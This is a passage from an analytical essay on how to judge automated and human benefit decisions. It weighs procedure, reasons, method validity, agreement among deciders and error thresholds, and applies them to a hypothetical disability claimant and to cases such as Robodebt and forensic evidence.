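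| Risk | the chance of error is low enough, given the harm an error would do | A probability, and a judgement of the harm on each side |

### Following the procedure

The required procedure covers who may decide, what notice the person gets and when she can respond. It is usually the easiest standard to check, since each step should leave a record, but a bad decision can still meet it. Michigan's unemployment agency could have sent every questionnaire on time and waited the full ten days for each reply, and most of its software's fraud findings would still have been wrong. Following the procedure is misleading evidence of a sound decision when no required step would uncover the fact on which the decision depends.

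It is harder to check whether a decision-maker has met the duty to consider the evidence. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, about a development on land that First Nations women held sacred. The law required a minister to consider what people had written to him about it, and he relied on a summary. Justice Kiefel, one of the judges, held that "a mere summary" of the documents "cannot suffice", because the minister would then be considering somebody else's view of them.

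By that test, an official who read only the half-page summary did not consider Mrs Dunn's evidence, even if the summary was accurate. The ruling concerned one minister's statutory duty, so it doesn't automatically apply to benefits officials. The duty would also be unworkable if it meant reading everything. In a later case the submissions ran to over 700 pages, which would take far more work to read than the eleven pages here, and Pasquale would require the minister to consider only the core arguments and the points that might decide the matter.

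The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, partly defends rubber-stamping (approving a recommendation with little thought) as one way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions with a tolerable amount of work. That seems right when recommendations are usually sound and mistakes are easy to fix. Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters such as a fishing licence, if the applicant can soon appeal to a person, but a disabled woman's income is not a simple, low-stakes matter.

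Samaha also doubts that anyone can easily audit officials for thoughtfulness, since the auditors would have to define rubber-stamping and then prove it.

### Removing the false grounds

A reason can be true and traceable but still insufficient. "She walked 300 metres on a good day" is an example, because the benefit depends on most days. If a letter gives several reasons and some are false, an assessor can test whether the decision survives without them:

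1. List every ground, including any that the letter relies on without stating.
2. Strike out each ground that is false, has no source or misstates the law.
3. Strike out whatever depended on those grounds.
4. Apply the legal test to what remains.
5. If the law gave the official a choice, ask whether she would have chosen the same result without the false grounds.

Suppose a licensing agency must refuse anyone with 15 or more points. An applicant has 19: 8 for a late tax return, 7 for an unpaid fine and 4 for a conviction. If the conviction belongs to another man with the same name, the applicant still has 15 points and the agency must still refuse him. If the fine is the mistake, he has 12 and the rule no longer requires a refusal.

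Suppose the law lets an official refuse anyone she considers unreliable, and she refuses a man because of a conviction, a tax return and a fine. If the conviction must be disregarded, she could still refuse him because of the tax return and the fine. But these may have seemed serious only because she also knew about the conviction, and its effect on her judgement cannot be subtracted like points from a score. The agency should have someone who never saw the conviction decide again.

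Decisions that rely on forbidden grounds should be judged more strictly. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that under American law, action based on race can be unlawful even if the government could have acted the same way for another reason. A refusal that counted the applicant's religion against him should therefore be overturned even if he has 19 points without it.

An agency can give good reasons for a wrong decision when its record is incomplete. Suppose it refuses a man help because his bank statement shows £20,000, which is above the limit. The reason is true, comes from the file and is sufficient in law. But £15,000 of the money belongs to his mother. He looks after it for her, and nobody asked him about it.

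### Reasons written after the fact

The stated reasons can also be true without being the reasons for the agency's decision. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, imagine an agency that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles past successful claims. A claimant might lose 50 points because her records say she walks, but only 25 if they add that she uses a walking frame and manages 300 feet. With enough such exceptions, nobody could explain a claimant's total score. The agency might then ask a language model to write reasons resembling those in past rulings.

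Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who loses a benefit is entitled to know the grounds on which the agency acted.
2. The agency acted on a score, built from correlations that nobody can put into words.
3. The language model predicts which words usually accompany such a result. It doesn't uncover the grounds.
4. So the letter gives her something other than the grounds, however convincing it is.

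Pasquale and Malgieri call such explanations "misleading post hoc constructs" and would reject them even if the model never invented a fact. They add that writing can change a judge's mind. A judge who has to explain why a statute applies may discover that it doesn't, and she loses that chance if a tool writes a fluent defense of her first impression.

One reply is that people also justify decisions afterwards, or not at all. Huq points out that a trial judge may overrule an objection without giving a reason. He also argues that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose the training data and the factors to count. Once in the code, these reasons may be harder to adapt to a particular case than a court's written reasons. The law professor Eugene Volokh would judge a computer-generated opinion by its quality, and let courts use it if readers couldn't tell it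 from the work of competent judges.

These replies only partly succeed. The design choices might explain why a model counts variable conditions against claimants in general, but they don't show whether Mrs Dunn said anything false. Volokh is right that a sound reason is still sound when software writes it, but the letter still has to give the agency's actual reason for refusing Mrs Dunn.

An agency's response to an error in its refusal letter can help show whether the stated reason was the real one. Suppose the claimant's adviser proves that paragraph 14, which the letter cites, doesn't exist. If the agency reconsiders the claim, the paragraph was probably a ground of the refusal. If it generates a new letter citing paragraph 9, paragraph 14 probably played no part in the decision.

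### A valid method, properly applied

Forensic scientists face a similar problem, because nobody may know who left a fingerprint. In 2016 President Obama's science advisers, known as PCAST, assessed several methods of comparing such traces. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of validity:

- Foundational validity means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its purpose.
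- Validity as applied means that the examiner is able to use the method reliably, did so in this case, and claims no more than the studies support.

DNA analysis of a sample from one person has foundational validity, but a laboratory can still mix up two samples, which is much more likely than two people sharing a DNA profile. Bitemark comparison lacks foundational validity, so its results are unreliable even when the examiner works carefully. In the few studies of it, examiners typically matched the wrong person more than 10% of the time and couldn't consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

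If an agency gives a well-tested model another Dunn's changes of address, the method may be valid but its application is not. An official's care is no evidence that an untested model works. PCAST stresses that experience, certification and agreement among practitioners cannot replace measured error rates.

A method may also be valid only within limits. When PCAST looked at software for analysing DNA from several people, it found good evidence only for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A benefits agency might likewise have evidence that its summaries are reliable for steady conditions, but no such evidence for variable ones.

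According to a later PCAST addendum, the US Department of Justice objected that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. The dispute was about which studies existed, and the addendum describes the FBI as clearly recognising the need for empirical evidence.

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) apply similar ideas to software used in decisions about people. They call a tool valid if it closely reflects what its designers intend to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent across occasions, users and conditions. A tool can be reliable without being valid, but a highly unreliable tool can't be valid. They describe three kinds of mismatch that undermine validity.

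| Mismatch | Example from Coston and colleagues | What it could be in Mrs Dunn's case |
|---|---|---|
| The tool predicts the wrong thing | Medical costs stood in for health and understated how ill black patients were | The score predicts misstatements, not how far she walks |
| The tool uses irrelevant facts | Developers used photographs of faces to predict criminality | The score rises with the length of her surname |
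| The test cases differ from the real ones | A lender tested a model only on people whose loans it had approved | The agency tested its summaries only on steady conditions |

Coston and colleagues suggest exposing the first mismatch by imagining an oracle that knows the future, deciding what to ask it, and comparing that question with the data. In child welfare, the question would be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The data might show only whether someone reported the family again, but people can report a family when there was no harm or fail to report one when there was. For Mrs Dunn, the question is how far she can walk on most days, and neither the score nor the summary contains the answer.

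Even a valid method gives some wrong results. If a test wrongly flags one innocent person in 50, an agency that applies it perfectly to 1,000 innocent people will accuse about 20 of them.

### Agreement between separate deciders

If competent people would all reach the same decision, the result doesn't depend on who decides. They have to decide separately, because knowing the expected answer can influence them. According to PCAST, an international committee found that confirmation bias, the tendency to confirm an existing suspicion, contributed to a false fingerprint identification after a terrorist bombing in Spain.

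The deciders should also be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient. If they can only grant or refuse, five officials might all refuse Mrs Dunn because the file doesn't prove her claim, although all five would have preferred to telephone her. Their unanimous refusal would then hide their shared view that they needed more evidence.

Agreement among experts is misleading when they have all learned the same mistake. American authorities reviewed old cases in which FBI examiners had compared hairs under a microscope. The initial results showed that examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the trials where prosecutors used their testimony against a defendant. A second examiner with the same training would probably have agreed with the first.

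### How sure the agency has to be

The risk standard accepts that some decisions will be wrong and compares the harm from each kind of mistake. Suppose a wrongful grant does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does 9, and let p be the probability that the claimant is ineligible.

- If the agency refuses, it does harm of 9 whenever she is eligible, so the expected harm is 9(1 − p).
- If it grants the claim, it does harm of 1 whenever she is ineligible, so the expected harm is p.

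Refusing does less expected harm only if:

9(1 − p) < p, so 9 < 10p, so p > 0.9

The agency should therefore refuse only if she is more than 90% likely to be ineligible. More generally, if a wrongful refusal is k times as bad as a wrongful grant, the threshold is k ÷ (k + 1).

| A wrongful refusal is | Refuse only if ineligibility is more probable than |
|---|---|
| as bad as a wrongful grant | 50% |
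| three times as bad | 75% |
| nine times as bad | 90% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |

If a claimant is 70% likely to be ineligible, and wrongly refusing an eligible claimant is nine times as harmful as wrongly granting an ineligible one, refusal has an expected harm of 2.7 (0.3 × 9) and a grant has an expected harm of 0.7 (0.7 × 1). An official who refuses because the claimant is "probably" ineligible in effect treats both mistakes as equally bad.

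The calculation changes if the agency can find out more. Suppose a telephone call would settle the question and costs 0.02 on the same scale, or a fiftieth of a wrongful grant. Refusing without calling then makes sense only if 9(1 − p) is below 0.02, which requires a probability of about 99.8%. Granting without calling makes sense only if the probability of ineligibility is below 2%. Between those figures, the agency should call. (A call that might not settle the matter is worth less, but would often still be worth making.)

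The ratio of nine to one is a judgement about harm, not a statistical result, and the harm differs between someone with savings and someone who will lose her home. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging rules derived from data by how individualised they are, how uncertain they are and how much harm they do. This is a useful correction to an agency setting a single threshold for everybody.

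The probability also has to be about the question the agency has to decide and take account of what the agency knows. When it does neither, comparing it with the threshold produces a precise result that doesn't answer that question.

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Even a sound probability may not justify a finding against one person. In a well-known example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid, and there are no tickets or witnesses. The organisers sue one spectator. He is 50.1% likely to have entered without paying, and a civil court normally requires only a probability above 50%. On that basis he would lose, and so would every other spectator, including the 499 who paid.

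Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. If 50 of the 1,000 spectators had paid, each spectator would be 95% likely to be a gatecrasher, which passes a 90% threshold. Suing all 1,000 would still mean taking money from 50 people who did nothing wrong, with no evidence that distinguishes them from the rest.

The blue bus example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts case in which a driver said that a bus had forced her into a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus, but the defendant was the only company licensed to run a route on that street. The court held that "mathematical chances" were not enough. In the philosophers' version, the Blue company runs 80% of the town's buses. Many people would not hold it liable on that figure alone, but would if a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was blue.

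Philosophers have offered several explanations of the difference:

- Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that individualised evidence has a suitable causal connection with the fact in dispute. The blue bus caused the witness to report a blue bus, whereas the accident had no part in producing the company's market share.
- David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher emphasise sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if, had the claim been false, the court would not have believed it. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue would still have run 80% of the buses.
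- Martin Smith relies on what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim this support if the claim's being false, despite the evidence, would need more explanation than its being true. If the witness is wrong, something must account for it, such as bad light or a lie. If the bus belonged to the other company, nothing needs explaining, because one bus in five does.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also connect sensitivity with incentives. A spectator who knows he will lose in court whether or not he pays for admission has less reason to pay. Similarly, if 100 unidentified buses cause accidents and courts always blame Blue, Blue pays for all 100 accidents although it caused only about 80, and its rival pays for none of the rest.

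Frederick Schauer replies, in outline, that all evidence depends on generalisations. A witness persuades us only because people who see a bus in good light are usually right about its colour. Rejecting good statistics also harms people. If courts never hold Blue liable in those 100 cases, about 80 people injured by its buses get nothing from the company, whereas always holding it liable would produce about 20 wrong findings.

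Schauer is right that individualised evidence can be worse than statistical evidence. A witness who is right 60% of the time is a poorer guide than a statistic that is right 95% of the time. But a person who paid for his ticket can still object that he could have done nothing to avoid losing the case.

Huq sees no obvious objection to using population statistics when the state is predicting something, and compares bail decisions with seat-belt laws. He thinks individualised evidence matters more when the state is establishing a past fact to hold someone responsible, particularly if it wants to deter others. Fraud findings and Robodebt's debts both belong in this second category. The averages used to calculate the Robodebt debts were not sensitive, since honest and dishonest claimants could have the same average.

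A disability decision assigns no blame, so it falls somewhere in between. The argument for individualised evidence there is mainly that it is inexpensive to get, since the agency can telephone the claimant, which has no equivalent in the case of the unknown bus.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq argues against a general right to a human decision. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Somebody looked into the case and found the mistake. Huq thinks it matters most whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it made an error in her case. Criminal courts also accept that some convictions will be wrong, and adding a human reviewer may produce more errors overall.

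He proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". The fuller version, quoted in *The Right to a Human Regulator?* (Yale Journal on Regulation), also "folds in due process, privacy, and equality values", so it requires more than scores that match frequencies. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that he wants "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", though he concedes that people may make some decisions better.

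Psyche's essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* explains how individual appeals can increase errors. Suppose mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low exam grades. If reviewers correct 20 wrong grades but also raise 30 that were right, there are ten more wrong grades than before.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted. Leaving out what can't be counted changes the nature of the decision, so a better score may only reflect better performance on a narrower question. But they agree with Huq that people often review software badly.

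Huq is persuasive about how to spend a limited budget for preventing errors, but less so about Taylor's case once someone has found the error in it. An agency may not be to blame for a mistake it couldn't reasonably have discovered, but if it keeps refusing her once it knows the truth, it is making a new decision and has no excuse. Courts accept the risk of convicting innocent people, but they don't use the general accuracy of trials as a reason to keep someone in prison after establishing that the person is innocent.

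### Mrs Dunn's refusal

Suppose her file contains only the original four documents, and her adviser has discovered that the policy ends at paragraph 12.

| Standard | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Probably not met | Nobody asked about most days, and the file doesn't show that the official read the transcript |
| Reasons | Not met | The letter treats a good day as a normal day and cites a paragraph that doesn't exist |
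| Validity | Not shown | The 95% test result doesn't show how the software handles variable conditions |
| Agreement | Not shown | Nobody else has decided the claim, and careful officials might first ask for more evidence |
| Risk | Not met | Nothing in the file justifies a probability above 90% |

Without the false grounds, the only ground left is her statement about walking to the shop on a good day. That statement is specific to her, but it doesn't depend on the answer to the legal question, because she would have said the same if she had been unable to leave her bed on the other four days.

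The agency could try to justify the refusal with a calculation. She could walk 200 metres on three days last week, so if she could do it on even one of the other four, she could do it on most days and doesn't qualify. The agency doesn't know about those four days, so it assumes a 50% chance that she could do it on each. If the days are independent, the chance that she couldn't do it on any of them is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. By this calculation, she is 94% likely to be ineligible, which is above the threshold.

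But the 94% comes almost entirely from assuming that the days are independent, and arthritis often flares up for several days at a time. If her four other days were all alike, knowing equally little about them would give a probability of 50%. The week may not be typical either. The 70% risk score doesn't help, because it is the chance of a misstatement, not the chance that she can walk 200 metres.

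The agency could have avoided most of this guesswork by asking a quick question. Its refusal is therefore a bad decision given the information it had and could easily have obtained, even if she turns out to be ineligible.

### When the standards conflict

The decision to refuse Mrs Dunn meets none of the standards, but in other cases the standards can conflict. Five officials may all refuse a claimant they think is 70% likely to be ineligible, even though the risk standard requires 90%. Officials may also make fewer errors if they follow a tool without question, even though the law requires them to think for themselves. In the first case, the agency should correct the threshold its officials use. In the second, it has a reason to ask for a change in the law, but not to ignore it.

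Giving reasons can also conflict with the need to decide quickly. Pasquale and Malgieri cite figures for about a million American disability claims, of which 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end. More than 200,000 people probably waited for money they were owed, some for years. The Social Security Administration already uses software to find the names of certain grave diseases on application forms so that it can handle those claims faster.

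Pasquale and Malgieri would let software grant a small share of the clearest claims without individual reasons, subject to regular audits, but never refuse a claim that is at all plausible. The 90% threshold also favours grants, but it would allow an automated refusal at 99%. Pasquale and Malgieri's rule is safer for refusals, because someone who is refused needs reasons she can contest, and she can't contest a percentage without knowing what it was based on. People whose claims are granted rarely need reasons, although taxpayers have an interest in the audits.

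The kind of failure should also determine the remedy. Voiding a decision means treating it as if the agency had never made it, and a fresh decision means the agency must decide the claim again. The following division is a proposal, not the law of any one country.

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agency had no power to decide, or used a forbidden ground | Void the decision |
| The software's rule misstated the law, as in Robodebt | Void every decision that depended on the rule |
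| No valid ground remains for a debt, a penalty or the end of a benefit | Void it, and let the agency start again only with proper evidence |
| No valid ground remains for refusing a new claim | Make a fresh decision after collecting the missing evidence |
| The remaining grounds might be enough, but the official had a choice | Make a fresh decision by someone who hasn't seen the false ground |
| The method was invalid, but true and sufficient reasons stand without it | Keep the decision and stop using the method |
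| The letter cites the wrong paragraph, but the right one exists and supports it | Correct the letter |

Voiding a decision helps most when the agency has taken something away. If the agency had stopped a benefit Mrs Dunn was already receiving, voiding that decision would restore her payments. But she is a new claimant, so voiding the refusal would only leave her claim undecided. She needs a fresh decision from an official who asks about her other days and doesn't see the old summary or the score.

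### Can good procedure hide bad results?

An agency could learn to pass these tests without making better decisions. It could record every step, generate letters with a source for each sentence, and train its officials to agree. But if the interview form has no question about bad days, eligible people would still be refused, even though their files looked flawless.

This objection is sound against procedure or agreement used alone. It is weaker against all five standards together, because an agency can't meet the validity standard by improving its paperwork. Somebody has to test the method on people whose circumstances are known, for example by having a physiotherapist observe a sample of claimants over several weeks. If the agency wrongly refuses many of those with variable conditions, it can't excuse the errors by pointing to tidy files. Whether reasons are sufficient also depends on the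 law, so a form that omits the legal question should fail that standard too.

The objection to judging decisions by their method has some force for individuals. A careful agency with a tested method will still refuse some eligible people, and a few of them will never be able to prove they were eligible. Judging each decision by whether it was correct is impossible while nobody knows the right answer, and it would also excuse an official who guessed correctly by tossing a coin.

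When the right answer later becomes known, it should override all five standards. By 2016, according to PCAST, new DNA tests had exonerated 342 convicted people in the United States. Some of their trials may have followed every rule and used methods that experts then agreed on, but that would not have justified keeping these people in prison.
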